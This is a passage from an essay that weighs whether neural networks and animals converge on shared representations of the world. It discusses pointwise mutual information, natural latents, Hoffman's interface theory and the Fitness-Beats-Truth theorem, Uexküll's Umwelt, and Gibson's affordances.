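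The best possible score turns out to be the pair's *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, plus a constant that is the same for every pair. PMI measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) · P(*b*)) ].

Suppose that breaking waves and gulls each occur with probability 0.2, and occur together with probability 0.1. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Their PMI is therefore log(0.1/0.04) = log 2.5, or about 0.92. The PMI would be zero if they occurred together with probability 0.04, and about −1.39 if they did so with probability 0.01.

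An example with 1,000 nearby pairs and 1,000 random ones shows why the learner arrives at this number. About 100 of the nearby pairs show a wave and then a gull, compared with 40 of the random ones. The odds that a pair with this combination is a nearby one are therefore 2.5 to 1, and the logarithm of those odds is 0.92. Training with twice as many random pairs would halve the odds and lower the logarithm by 0.69. The drop would be the same for every other combination, which is where the constant comes from.

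A second learner gets the sentences instead of the pictures. If the sensors lose no information, each event always produces the same picture and the same sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence. The sentences about waves and gulls then occur together exactly as often as the pictures do, so the second learner also arrives at 0.92. The learners agree without seeing each other's data because both are in effect counting the same events.

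The lists of numbers can't always reproduce the PMIs exactly, as the example of the waves and gulls shows. Each list is a point in space, and the squared distance between the points for *a* and *b* is PMI(*a*, *a*) + PMI(*b*, *b*) − 2 · PMI(*a*, *b*). Suppose a wave occurs near another wave with probability 0.05, and a gull occurs near another gull with the same probability. The first two terms are then about 0.22 each, and the squared distance is −1.39, which is impossible because a squared distance can't be negative. An exact match requires events that persist, so that each occurs near itself more than near other events.

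Huh and colleagues prove that a learner's representation can exactly match the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between events if the world is smooth enough, but their proof covers only worlds in which no two different events occur together more often than chance. They call the condition somewhat strict and argue that convergence does not need an exact match. That is plausible, though two learners that both fail to match the PMIs exactly may differ from them in different ways.

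### Colours learned from pixels and from words

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on a collection of small photographs. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels no more than four pixels apart, counted how often each pair of colours occurred together, and computed the PMIs. They then placed the colours in three dimensions using multidimensional scaling, the method behind Shepard's colour circle. For language, they put 20 colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red", fed these to networks trained only on text, and placed the words according to the distances between the networks' representations.

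Pixels and words gave roughly the same arrangement of colours once the results were rotated, rescaled and, if necessary, flipped. Both arrangements also resembled a standard colour space designed so that colours an equal distance apart look equally different to people. A similar result for words, by Abdou and colleagues in 2021, had prompted the study.

The pixel counts included no information about words, so the resemblance needs explaining. One possible source is light in the world, since colours change gradually across most surfaces. Another is human vision. The cameras recorded red, green and blue because those suit human eyes, and the text came from people who named the colours they saw. Human colour vision had therefore shaped both sets of data before any network received them, so the experiment can't separate the structure of light from the structure of human sight.

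### When sensors lose information

Real sensors lose information. Touch conveys the shape of a ball but not its colour. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases they suggest a weaker hypothesis, that two networks agree only as far as the information their inputs share and the capacity of each network allow. This is a much weaker claim than convergence on a single model, because that limit could be low for most pairs of sensors.

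Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four members of the team, makes the same point in Quanta Magazine. He argues that the team compared networks on Wikipedia pictures and their captions, which contain similar information by design, while most data are hard to translate from one medium to another. That is why people still go to art museums when they could read the catalogue. Huh and colleagues also worry that networks might converge because of their makers' habits, since researchers often want systems that resemble humans and build them for the same few kinds of chip.

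A newer theorem covers training methods closer to current practice, but it keeps the assumption about sensors. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn to give similar outputs for paired inputs, such as two photographs of one scene, while a second part of the training objective stops them from giving the same output for every input. Balestriero and LeCun proved that networks trained separately on different kinds of data end up with the same representation, apart from a rotation, under three conditions. The sensors must lose no information, the training pairs must link the same states of the world for each kind of data, and the best solution must be unique apart from rotation.

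Li (2026) replied in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that the uniqueness condition generally fails if both members of every pair show exactly the same state. For example, a world might have three equally common states, a cat, a dog and a lorry, and networks that must describe each with one number. The training objective requires the numbers to have a mean of zero and a variance of one.

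| | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Network B | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

Both networks give every view of a cat the same number, and do likewise for dogs and lorries, so both score perfectly. Yet network B puts cats with dogs, while network A puts them at opposite ends, and the two sets of numbers are uncorrelated. The training gave no information that cats are more like dogs than like lorries. To provide it, some training pairs must link different but related states, as nearness in time links waves and gulls.

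Balestriero and LeCun's formal definition does allow pairs of that kind, and the theorem is then nontrivial. But the arrangement that the networks share depends on which states the pairs link, and the person who designs the training partly determines those links. Balestriero and LeCun also acknowledge that a caption describes only part of a photograph, and that Huh and colleagues' argument remains unproved for sensors that lose information.

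### Differences as errors

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues described an "Anna Karenina scenario" for neural networks, in which all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way, while poor networks differ because each has its own faults. The name comes from Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Huh and colleagues add that the shared representation reflects reality. This addition matters because successful networks could also be alike by sharing a mistake.

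Bosch and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to the individual dimensions of a representation. Dimensions that several systems share would capture the true structure of the world, and the rest would be errors or signs of unfinished learning. They trace this to the realist idea that the world has one structure independent of any observer. They prefer a pragmatist standard, by which a good representation captures the differences that matter for a system's goals. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is but doesn't need to simulate every particle.

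Suppose one network sorts mushrooms by shape and another by whether they are edible. On the Anna Karenina reading, at least one of them has more to learn. A realist can defend this by saying that a capable network must do both jobs and so needs both distinctions. This defence works only if "capable" means capable of every task, which no animal or machine has to be.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) take a position in between in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They write that researchers still do not agree on what representations converge towards, and propose that each object has a list of attributes, such as "furry" or "has wheels", that is the same for every network. In their model, networks differ partly because of errors from noise, which more data would reduce, and partly because they weight the attributes differently, depending on their design and training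 goals. Differences in weighting could persist even in excellent networks. The model would also explain why networks can place similar items near a given item while differing in their overall layout, the pattern reported in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

### Concepts that any two agents could translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure of translating a concept into another agent's terms, even if the other thinks quite differently. Their agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different *latent variables*, quantities that neither agent observes directly. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

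- **Mediation:** once its value is known, neither observation carries any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out its value.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. Two portions of the gas that are some distance apart each give a precise estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one portion reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

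Bob may use any variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain of working out her variable from his if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable must capture everything that the two portions of gas have in common, including the temperature, so it must determine the temperature. For the converse, Bob could choose a complete description of either portion as his variable, since either description trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can recover her variable in both cases only if each portion determines it on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

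The result also holds approximately. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both. Someone who has seen one batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the other, where 1 bit would be complete uncertainty. Any variable that fully explains the link between the batches must therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side. With only one flip in each batch, the uncertainty about the other batch would be over 0.9 bits, so the guarantee would be worthless and Bob would not need anything like the concept of a biased coin.

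These conditions are strong, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one. The agents must already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same two observations, which a bee and a bat could not do for the ultraviolet pattern on a petal. Bob may also have any number of concepts that Alice lacks. The theorem therefore fits the middle claim better than the strong one, since it identifies particular regularities that are hard to leave out and lets everything else differ. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the link between the observations and so should suit any system with limited capacity. They present this as an intuition and do not prove it.

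### What a shared arrangement is about

*The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that matching arrangements do not settle what a representation is about. This objection rests on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. Suppose a certain state occurs in an animal's brain whenever it sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might mean "dog", which seems the natural reading, and then the animal mistook the horse for a dog. Or it might mean "dog, or horse in poor light", and then the animal made no mistake. The correlations fit both meanings, and finding a second animal with the same correlations would not help to choose between them.

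The mathematics of Huh and colleagues has this gap too. They allow an "event" to be just a label for a set of observations, with no physical meaning, and this leaves the PMIs unchanged. Two networks that agree on 0.92 for waves and gulls might both have captured a fact about coasts or about where people like to take photographs.

Teleosemantic theories tie what a state represents to its function. In the classical versions, functions come from evolution, which would exclude neural networks. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions to come from learning and feedback. To apply his account, researchers would have to find out which internal states a network uses and how those states help it succeed at a task. Two networks whose internal states are arranged the same way might represent different things if they perform different tasks.

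The criticism does not dispute that the networks converge, and defenders of the more modest reading of the hypothesis can accept it. It matters more for the comparison Huh and colleagues draw with convergent realism, the view that successful science is converging on the truth, because agreement between networks is not enough to support that comparison.

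## The view that perception is tuned to survival and not to truth

Agreement is weak evidence of truth when those who agree share an origin, whether they are people or networks. Hoffman points out in *The Interface Theory of Perception* that everyone who looks at the Necker cube, a line drawing on a flat page, sees a solid cube. People agree because they belong to one species and their brains construct the same thing. Hoffman thinks all perception works this way. In his theory, evolution tuned perception to *fitness*, an organism's success in surviving and reproducing, rather than to the structure of the world.

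### Icons on a screen

The theory takes its name from the computer interface. The icon for a text file may be green, rectangular and in the middle of the screen, but the file itself has no colour or shape and is not in the middle of the computer. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits and voltages, so the user can edit or delete the file without understanding them. According to Hoffman, human perception is a similar interface, with space and time as its desktop and physical objects as its icons. A critic might ask why he would not pick up a rattlesnake if it is only an icon. He answers that icons should be taken seriously, though not literally, because dragging a file's icon to the bin can destroy months of work.

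Hoffman's best evidence comes from other animals. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles that ignored females and swarmed over discarded beer bottles, which were brown, glossy and dimpled like a female's wing cases. Dragonflies find water by the polarized light it reflects, and sometimes lay their eggs on shiny gravestones. Researchers readily accept that insects rely on such shortcuts. Hoffman asks why humans should be an exception, since the same process of selection produced their eyes and brains.

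A sceptical columnist in Scientific American asked how a more accurate perception of reality could fail to be adaptive. Hoffman answered that accuracy about irrelevant matters does not help someone who has to jump out of the way of a snake. Fitness also depends on the organism and its needs, not just on the state of the world. Raw beef benefits a hungry cheetah, but not a cow or a cheetah looking for a mate.

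All this is compatible with the modest idea that each species perceives only the part of reality it needs. Hoffman makes the much stronger claim that space, time, shape and position are the wrong vocabulary for describing reality, so no correction could make human perceptions true. On this view, DNA and neurons do not exist when nobody perceives them, although something else exists then.

He also predicts that no physical object has a definite position, momentum or spin when nobody observes it, and he cites experiments on pairs of particles as confirmation. Those experiments rule out theories in which particles carry preset values and cannot influence one another at a distance. Theories that allow such influences can still give particles definite positions, as David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics does. The case for interface theory therefore depends mainly on the argument from evolution.

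### The simulations

Hoffman and his colleagues tested that argument by simulating games between organisms. A typical world has three territories, each with a random amount of food and water between 0 and 100. Each organism has a fixed rule that assigns a percept to every state of the world. The organisms choose territories and reproduce according to the payoffs they collect. A strategy spreads if its average payoff *f* exceeds the population average *φ*, because its share *x* of the population changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *φ*).

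Hoffman reports that strategies that perceived the world accurately died out when they competed against strategies that had the same number of percepts but were tuned to payoffs. In many cases they lost even to rivals with far fewer percepts. They had a chance of surviving only when payoff rose steadily with the amount of a resource.

In a simulation by Justin Mark, robots collected drink cans from a grid in which each square held up to ten cans. The payoffs for 0 to 10 cans were 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. A robot saw every square as red or green, and its genes determined which numbers of cans looked red. After 500 generations, the skilled robots saw 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans as one colour and 2 to 8 cans as the other.

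If all numbers of cans are equally common, squares of the first colour are worth 0.5 points on average and squares of the second are worth 6.6. A robot that used its colours to separate small numbers (0 to 5) from large ones (6 to 10) would preserve the true order of the quantities. But squares of its two colours would be worth 4.8 and 3.8 points on average, so the colours would not help it much in foraging.

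The evolved robots do better because they confuse an empty square with a full one, but this is only an advantage because they have too few colours to show every number of cans. A robot with eleven colours could see the exact number and still head for the best squares. Hoffman thinks the shortage is realistic, because a truth-seeker has to process more irrelevant detail as the world gets more complicated.

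### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Simulations can miss cases, so the mathematician Chetan Prakash looked for a general proof. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues consider an organism that receives a percept from each of several territories and has to choose a territory. For each percept, the organism has a probability for every state of the world that might have caused it, and it knows how much fitness each state would give it.

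An organism using the "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state for each percept and chooses the percept whose most probable state has the highest payoff. An organism using the "Fitness-only" strategy considers every possible state for each percept. It multiplies each state's payoff by its probability, adds the results to get the expected payoff, and chooses the percept for which this is highest.

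Suppose a deer must choose between a grey salt lick and a white one. It needs some salt, but too much is harmful, so a medium amount is best.

| Salt in the lick | Payoff | Probability if grey | Probability if white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 4 | 90% | 0% |
| Medium | 10 | 10% | 45% |
| Too much | 2 | 0% | 55% |
| Expected payoff | | 4.6 | 5.6 |

A deer using Truth concludes that the grey lick has little salt and the white one too much. Since little salt pays 4 and too much pays 2, it chooses the grey lick and gets 4.6 on average. A deer using Fitness-only chooses the white lick and gets 5.6. The Truth deer loses because it ignores the 45% chance that the white lick is ideal. If deer faced this choice again and again, Fitness-only would take over the population. (In the example that Prakash and colleagues give, with three kinds of food, Truth earns 5 and Fitness-only 6.6.)

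Fitness-only by definition picks the option with the highest expected payoff, so Truth can do no better than make the same choice. The proof estimates how often that happens by counting *n* ways for both strategies to favour the same one of *n* percepts, then dividing by the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways of pairing percepts. The result is 2/(*n* − 1), so Fitness-only should drive Truth to extinction with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), which is 78% for ten percepts and 98% for a hundred.

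### What the theorem defeats

The name "Fitness-only" is misleading, because the winning deer uses every probability in the table. A third deer that tried to form the most accurate picture of the licks would conclude that the white lick has a 55% chance of holding too much salt and a 45% chance of holding a medium amount. If it then weighed the payoffs, it would choose the white lick and get 5.6, as the Fitness-only deer does. If its probabilities were badly wrong, it would choose badly. The theorem therefore shows only that Fitness-only beats a truth-seeker that discards everything except its best guess. In the theorem, the winner and loser have the same percepts and differ only in how they use them.

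Prakash and colleagues define the Truth strategy as choosing the most probable state of the world, because that choice is the most likely to be right. They say they describe both strategies in terms of probable world states only to compare them fairly, and that they reject the idea that perception is inference about an objective world. They therefore state the result in the abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), as conditional on the assumption that perception involves such inference. The theorem is at most an argument against that assumption, and a researcher can keep the assumption by retaining all the probabilities instead of only the most probable state.

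The proof's method of counting is also doubtful. It treats every pairing of the two strategies' favourites as equally likely, on the ground that payoffs and probabilities can both be "pretty much arbitrary". But Truth's choice also depends on the payoffs, and when the organism is nearly sure of the most probable state, that state contributes the most to the expected payoff. If an organism had ten percepts, each of which identified the state of the world with 99% reliability, the two strategies would nearly always choose alike, but the formula gives Fitness-only at least a 78% chance of winning.

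The equal weighting would make more sense if neighbouring states had unrelated payoffs, so that 50 litres of water was ideal, 51 fatal and 52 harmless. The proof allows such payoffs, but real payoffs usually change gradually, so a guess close to the truth is almost as good as the truth.

Hoffman defends the assumption by arguing that payoffs that rise steadily with a resource are a vanishingly small share of all possible payoff functions, and that bodies need medium amounts of many things to stay in balance. The second point is sound, but a payoff that rises smoothly to a peak and then falls is still very far from random.

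Prakash, Fields and colleagues have since proved versions of the first point in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*. They show that randomly chosen payoff functions almost never preserve structures such as order when the world has many states. For ten amounts of a resource, for example, only one of the 3,628,800 possible rankings by payoff matches the ranking by amount. Choosing payoff functions at random resembles Wolpert's averaging over every possible target, and it is open to the same objection. If payoffs have no connection to the structure of the world, we should expect tracking them to reveal none of that structure.

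More recently, Dalla Riva has treated the theorem as the special case of an organism with one task in *Between Interface and Truth*. Dalla Riva argues that creatures with many goals need perceptions that preserve the distinctions those goals depend on.

### Do perception researchers hold the view he attacks?

A critic writing in the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* objects that few perception researchers would deny the role of evolution, and that Hoffman takes this familiar point to an extreme. Others think he misdescribes his opponents. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen complained that Hoffman's definition of veridical perception absurdly requires a percept to be identical to the thing perceived. Leiter (2019) posted Hoffman's summary of their dispute in *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*.

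Hoffman replied that he requires only that relations among percepts mirror relations in the world, as when larger amounts always look brighter. Strategies of that kind lost in the simulations too. He also quotes a 1999 textbook in which Stephen Palmer wrote that vision is useful "precisely because it is so accurate", and cites Zygmunt Pizlo's view that people recover the true three-dimensional shapes of objects. A contributor to the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* likewise describes a widespread assumption that the brain tracks real properties, so that if one apple feels softer than another, it is softer.

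So many researchers do hold the general view that Hoffman attacks. The objection has more force against the theorem. Hoffman describes the loser as an "omniscient realist", who perceives all of reality and nothing else, and says he knows of no perception scientist who believes in that. The strategy that Prakash and colleagues define is more realistic, because many models of vision do pick the most probable scene. But those models belong to Bayesian decision theory, in which anyone choosing between salt licks should weigh every possible payoff by its probability, as the Fitness-only strategy does and the Truth strategy does not.

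Wilson, in *Interface Theory Vs Gibson*, takes nearly the opposite view. He considers interface theory an elegant formalization of mainstream psychology, in which the brain infers and represents the world. He argues that any problems the theory raises apply only to mainstream psychology, and not to James Gibson's ecological approach, in which animals perceive their surroundings directly, without inference. The conditional wording of the published theorem supports Wilson on this point.

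Rainer Mausfeld has questioned whether truth matters to the science of perception, because that science studies how the perceptual system works internally. Hoffman replies that truth matters to the separate question of why the system evolved to work as it does.

### Does the argument undermine itself?

Evolutionary theory is about organisms, DNA and food in space and time. Hoffman uses the theory to argue that none of these things exists when unperceived. In *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, Allan (2022) argues that Hoffman refutes himself and oversimplifies evolutionary theory.

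Hoffman answers that he needs only "universal Darwinism", the abstract process of variation, selection and retention, which other writers have applied to the spread of ideas as well as to animals. Physical objects helped biologists formulate the theory, but he thinks they can now be dropped from it. Bagwell (2023) argues in *Debunking interface theory* that this reply leads to a fatal dilemma.

This reply deprives Hoffman of some of his evidence. An abstract process of selection contains no information about which payoffs are common. Biologists learned that too much salt is harmful by studying bodies and salt. Without such facts, Hoffman has only the assumption that payoffs are random. He could instead present the argument as a *reductio*, in which the ordinary picture of the world implies its own falsehood. But a *reductio* shows only that at least one assumption is false, and the assumption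 of random payoffs is much easier to reject than the belief that food exists.

A related worry is that if selection does not favour true perceptions, it may not favour sound logic or mathematics either, and the theorem depends on both. Hoffman answers that each faculty needs separate study, and that selection may well favour accurate arithmetic. An animal that can tell that two apples are worth about twice as much as one has an advantage over a rival that cannot. This is reasonable, but it fits poorly with his use of the theorem to side with the psychologist Steven Pinker against the idea that the function of cognition is to form true beliefs.

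### What the theory implies for the middle and strong claims

If interface theory is right, the strong claim is false for evolved creatures. A cheetah and a cow face different payoffs, so nothing would make their percepts evolve towards a common arrangement, and a bigger brain would only give each a better version of its own interface. Convergence between neural networks would not show otherwise, because the photographs and sentences in Huh and colleagues' comparisons came from human beings, and the networks might be converging on the human interface.

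The middle claim holds up better than Hoffman's language suggests. If all numbers of cans are equally common, the colours that Mark's robots evolved carry 0.95 bits of information about the number of cans in a square. Colours that separate small numbers from large ones would carry only slightly more, 0.99 bits. The evolved colours don't preserve the order of the quantities, but they do reflect how payoff depends on the number of cans, which is a real regularity in the robots' environment.

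Hoffman rejects Shepard's view that minds reflect the world's three dimensions. He bases his argument on a result that he and his colleagues call the Invention of Symmetry theorem. In a simple case, a creature turns on the spot in quarter turns and has four views, so after four turns it sees the first view again. Many states of the world may produce each view, and a turn may change one state into another in any way, as long as every state that produces one view leads to a state that produces the next. The world itself might therefore contain nothing that rotates. Hoffman concludes that perceptions can be perfectly orderly and predictable while revealing nothing about the world except the minimum number of states it must have.

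That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem assumes that the creature's actions take each of the four groups of states to the next in a cycle. If the creature's views follow the same cycle, it has captured a fact about how the world responds to it. The theorem does show that the creature cannot infer from its views that it lives in a space like the one it sees. That result is a problem for Shepard, but not for the middle claim, which does not specify which regularities a system must capture.

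## The view that each kind of system has its own perceptual world

An animal can respond to some real features of the world and miss nearly all the others. In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) asked readers to imagine a soap bubble around every creature in a meadow, filled with whatever that creature perceives. Anyone who stepped into the field mouse's bubble would lose many of the meadow's colours and find new relations among the things that remained. For Uexküll, an animal's *Umwelt* consists of everything it perceives and everything it does.

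### The tick

His best-known example is a female tick that has mated and needs one meal of blood before she lays her eggs. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig. She waits there until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and then she drops. If she lands on something warm, she finds a hairless spot and drinks. Otherwise, she climbs back up. She doesn't taste the blood, and in experiments with artificial membranes, ticks drank any liquid at the right temperature.

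The deer's shape, colour and voice play no part in this. The tick's few cues are enough because they occur together: a warm thing that smells of butyric acid is nearly always a mammal. Her perception captures a narrow regularity, but she has too few tasks to be much of a test of the middle claim.

Ticks sense more than Uexküll thought. Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, released ticks in a box a metre long with a warm plate at one end. The ticks walked to the plate, but not when foil covered it. Foil blocks nearly all radiant heat but still lets the plate warm the air and the floor. Sealing a tiny pit on the ticks' front legs with wax also stopped them from finding the plate. Carr and Salgado estimate that a female of one species could detect a person's body heat from up to 4 metres away in ideal conditions. The organ that contains the pit also detects carbon dioxide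 and humidity, according to *Sensing of Volatile Organic Compounds by Haller's Structure in Ixodidae Tick*.

An earlier experiment had found that ticks don't use radiant heat, but its heat source was a warm tube wrapped in foil and cellophane. When Carr and Salgado wrapped a cylinder of water at 37 °C in the same way, their thermal camera read 24.6 °C, so the ticks in the earlier experiment had hardly any radiant heat to detect. This doesn't undermine the idea of an Umwelt, but it shows how hard it is to establish that something lies outside an animal's Umwelt.

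### Selecting a world or constructing one

Feiten (2020), in *Mind After Uexküll*, distinguishes two senses in which Uexküll used the word *Umwelt*. In the modest sense, an Umwelt is the part of the physical world that an animal's body allows it to sense and act on. In a later translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, Uexküll compares the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. In the fuller sense, an Umwelt is the world as the animal experiences it, which the animal has to construct, including the space in which things appear. Uexküll took this idea from Kant and gave it a bodily basis. In an early work, he replaced Kant's inborn form of space with the three semicircular canals of the inner ear.

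He also called it an illusion that all living beings share one world with one space and one time. He argued that even a single person lives in several spaces that partly conflict. Two compass points a little over a centimetre apart feel separate on the back of the neck but merge into one as the experimenter moves them down the back. As someone lifts a cup to their lips, it looks larger but feels the same size in the hand.

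These observations show that the senses divide up space differently. They are poor evidence against a common space, because the compass experiment proves nothing unless the points really do stay the same distance apart. Uexküll answered that scientists and their instruments never get outside the human Umwelt either, but in that case no measurement could count for or against his claim.

The two senses also apply differently to machines. Uexküll developed the concept to attack the idea that animals are machines, and he thought only a living subject could have an Umwelt. Feiten contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Andy Clark, who thinks a simple robot could have an Umwelt without experiencing anything. Anyone who says a neural network has an Umwelt must either use the modest sense or argue that the network has experiences.

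### Gibson's affordances

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a 1979 chapter, the American psychologist James Gibson agreed that different animals notice different things but insisted that they all live in one world. He coined the word *affordance* for what the surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. Ground affords support if it is level, flat, large and firm enough for the animal. A pond's surface supports a water bug but not a deer. Most people can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one, and a ledge that is a seat for an adult may be too high for a child.

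An affordance depends on the animal's body but not on what the animal wants or thinks. The psychologist Kurt Koffka had held that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox affords posting letters all the time, and that people over the age of six know this whether or not they have a letter. He would disagree with Hoffman on the same ground. In Hoffman's theory, raw beef has no value to a cheetah that is looking for a mate, but in Gibson's theory it still affords eating to that cheetah.

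Gibson's realism also allows for mistakes. Someone who walks into a closed glass door has taken glass for air, because the light reaching their eyes was much the same as through an open doorway. When experimenters laid a strong sheet of glass over a drop, many infants patted the glass but would not crawl onto it. Both responses are errors only if the glass is there regardless of what anyone perceives.

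Gibson thought that animals could usually perceive affordances directly because light carries the information they need. If someone walks towards a tree at one metre per second from 8 metres away, the trunk takes 4 seconds to double in apparent width, then 2 seconds to double again, then 1. This accelerating growth, called *looming*, signals a collision. It follows from geometry, so it is available to both bees and humans, whatever colours they see. Gibson's view is very close to the middle claim, because he thought that animals pick up real structure but that each kind picks up the parts that matter to its way of life.

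Some of Gibson's successors want to keep both his single world and Uexküll's many worlds. *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* (2020) describes a proposal by Baggs and Chemero to distinguish the physical world, the habitat of a species and the Umwelt of an individual. Feiten objects that if the physical world contains no meaning, no part of it can either. This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to explain experience merely by selecting part of the physical world. It is weaker against affordances, because the height of a ledge relative to a child's legs is an ordinary physical fact about a world that contains both. One can establish what a system encodes without settling what, if anything, it experiences.

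### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

In April 2026 Bosch and colleagues turned the idea into the hypothesis that a system's representations depend on its surroundings, its sensors, the actions it can take, its goals and its resources, such as energy. For a neural network, the corresponding constraints are its design, training data and training objective. Under this hypothesis, two systems' representations differ except where their constraints overlap.

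These constraints often conflict, so the result is a compromise. People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, and processing the whole visual field that finely would take a brain roughly ten times larger. An animal that has to flee from a predator-shaped blur gains nothing by waiting for a sharper picture. A coarse representation can therefore be the right one for the animal that has it. The overlap between two systems can also be quite abstract. Light-sensitive cells evolved several times independently. Bosch and colleagues attribute this to similar pressures on the animals, an explanation that does not require one solution to be best for all of them.

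The hypothesis and the strong claim lead to different expectations:

| | Strong claim | Umwelt Representation Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Representations of well-adapted systems | One cluster | Several clusters, which may overlap |
| Differences between systems | Noise, or unfinished learning | Often systematic and useful |
| Effect of more data and capacity | Differences fade | Differences in goals and bodies keep systems apart |
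| Networks built under unusual constraints | Join the existing cluster as they improve | May form new clusters |

Bosch and colleagues attribute the similarities that researchers have found between networks, and between networks and human brains, to a shared human Umwelt. People supplied the networks' data and gave them features that resemble human vision, such as processing in a hierarchy of stages. The studies may therefore have sampled one small region of a much larger space. To find where the similarity ends, the team wants researchers to train networks on smells or echoes, give them different objectives, limit their energy or put them in bodies. If today's networks match human brains but not those of other animals, the match isn't universal.

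Proponents of this view also want stricter measurements. Many studies translate one system's representation into another's using a formula with many adjustable values, and a flexible enough formula can make quite different systems look alike. Averaging over a whole brain can also hide differences, since two networks may get the same score by predicting different parts of its activity.

### Are the differences useful or only systematic?

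Bosch and colleagues base much of their case on differences that they consider too orderly to be noise. They point to differences between people as well as between species. Learning to read can produce a brain region that specializes in written words, and long experience with Pokémon characters or cars can have a similar effect. Many artificial neural networks recognize objects by texture, whereas people rely more on overall shape.

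However, a systematic difference need not be useful. A brain region for reading is clearly useful to a reader, but colour blindness is just as systematic, and it is hard to see it as a solution to a problem that only colour-blind people have. The preference for texture might suit a network's training task, or it might be a defect that many networks share and that better training would remove. It counts against the strong claim only if it persists as networks improve. Bosch and colleagues even include differences between networks that started training from different random numbers. A random start serves no goal, and the differences it causes look like the noise that a defender of the strong claim would expect.

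They also point out that networks that recognize dog breeds use different features from networks that detect tumours, and that neither kind is a better model of the world. This doesn't count against Huh and colleagues, who had already exempted systems with one narrow job and systems that receive fundamentally different information. The two camps disagree about systems that receive the same information and perform many tasks, but have different goals or bodies. The differences between animals are weak evidence about that case, because animals with different bodies usually receive different information as well.

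### Mirrors and maps

The underlying disagreement is about what a *world model*, an internal model that predicts how the environment changes, is supposed to achieve. Bosch and colleagues describe the realist's ideal as a mirror of nature and their own pragmatist ideal as a map for action, which different users may draw differently and equally well. On the pragmatist account, language and vision networks resemble each other because both need the same coarse causal structure to perform well.

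One of their reasons for preferring maps is that neuroscientists already study how an animal's surroundings, goals and anatomy relate to its behaviour, and seldom need to ask whether its representations correspond to objective truth. That is a sensible reason to adopt a method, but it isn't evidence that no single best representation exists.

The contrast between guiding action and representing the world accurately is also less sharp than it looks. A sailor's chart shows depths and a walker's map shows footpaths, but both have to put the coastline in the right place. Maps help people act because they are accurate about the things their users need to know about.

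### What would refute the hypothesis?

Bosch and colleagues allow that all animals may represent a few basic features, such as solid obstacles, so their disagreement with the strong claim is about how common and important such features are.

By Gibson's standard, even whether something is an obstacle depends on the animal's body. A hedge stops a horse but not a wren, so it is an obstacle only to the horse. Both animals may represent whether something is too solid to pass through, but the horse would group the hedge with walls and the wren would group it with open gates. On a measure that compares how two systems arrange the same items, the animals would differ on hedges because their bodies differ, even though they make the same distinction.

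The larger problem is that the hypothesis can accommodate almost any result. If two systems agree, one can say that their constraints overlapped, and if they disagree, that their constraints differed. Bosch and colleagues illustrate the two positions by drawing the same simulated data twice, once as a single cluster surrounded by failures and once as several successful clusters. The drawings make their idea clear, but because both fit the same data, a picture of clusters can't show which position is right.

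The hypothesis becomes testable if researchers measure the constraints before they compare the representations. Similarity should then fall as the constraints diverge, even among larger and better-trained systems. If networks with different designs, goals and bodies, all receiving the same information, instead grew steadily more alike until their constraints no longer predicted how they differed, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. A defender could still point to some overlap in the constraints that the researchers had missed, and Bosch and colleagues give no rule for deciding whether, for example, a new sensor matters more than a new goal. Every system is also constrained by the same physical world. If that constraint alone were enough to produce agreement, the hypothesis would be no different from the strong claim.

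### One model with many perceptual worlds

In a footnote, Bosch and colleagues consider a very large model, trained on enormous amounts of data, that combines every Umwelt. They predict that it would need some way to select the information relevant to each situation, and that only parts of it would resemble any particular animal. They set this possibility aside because it doesn't help explain the differences between actual species.

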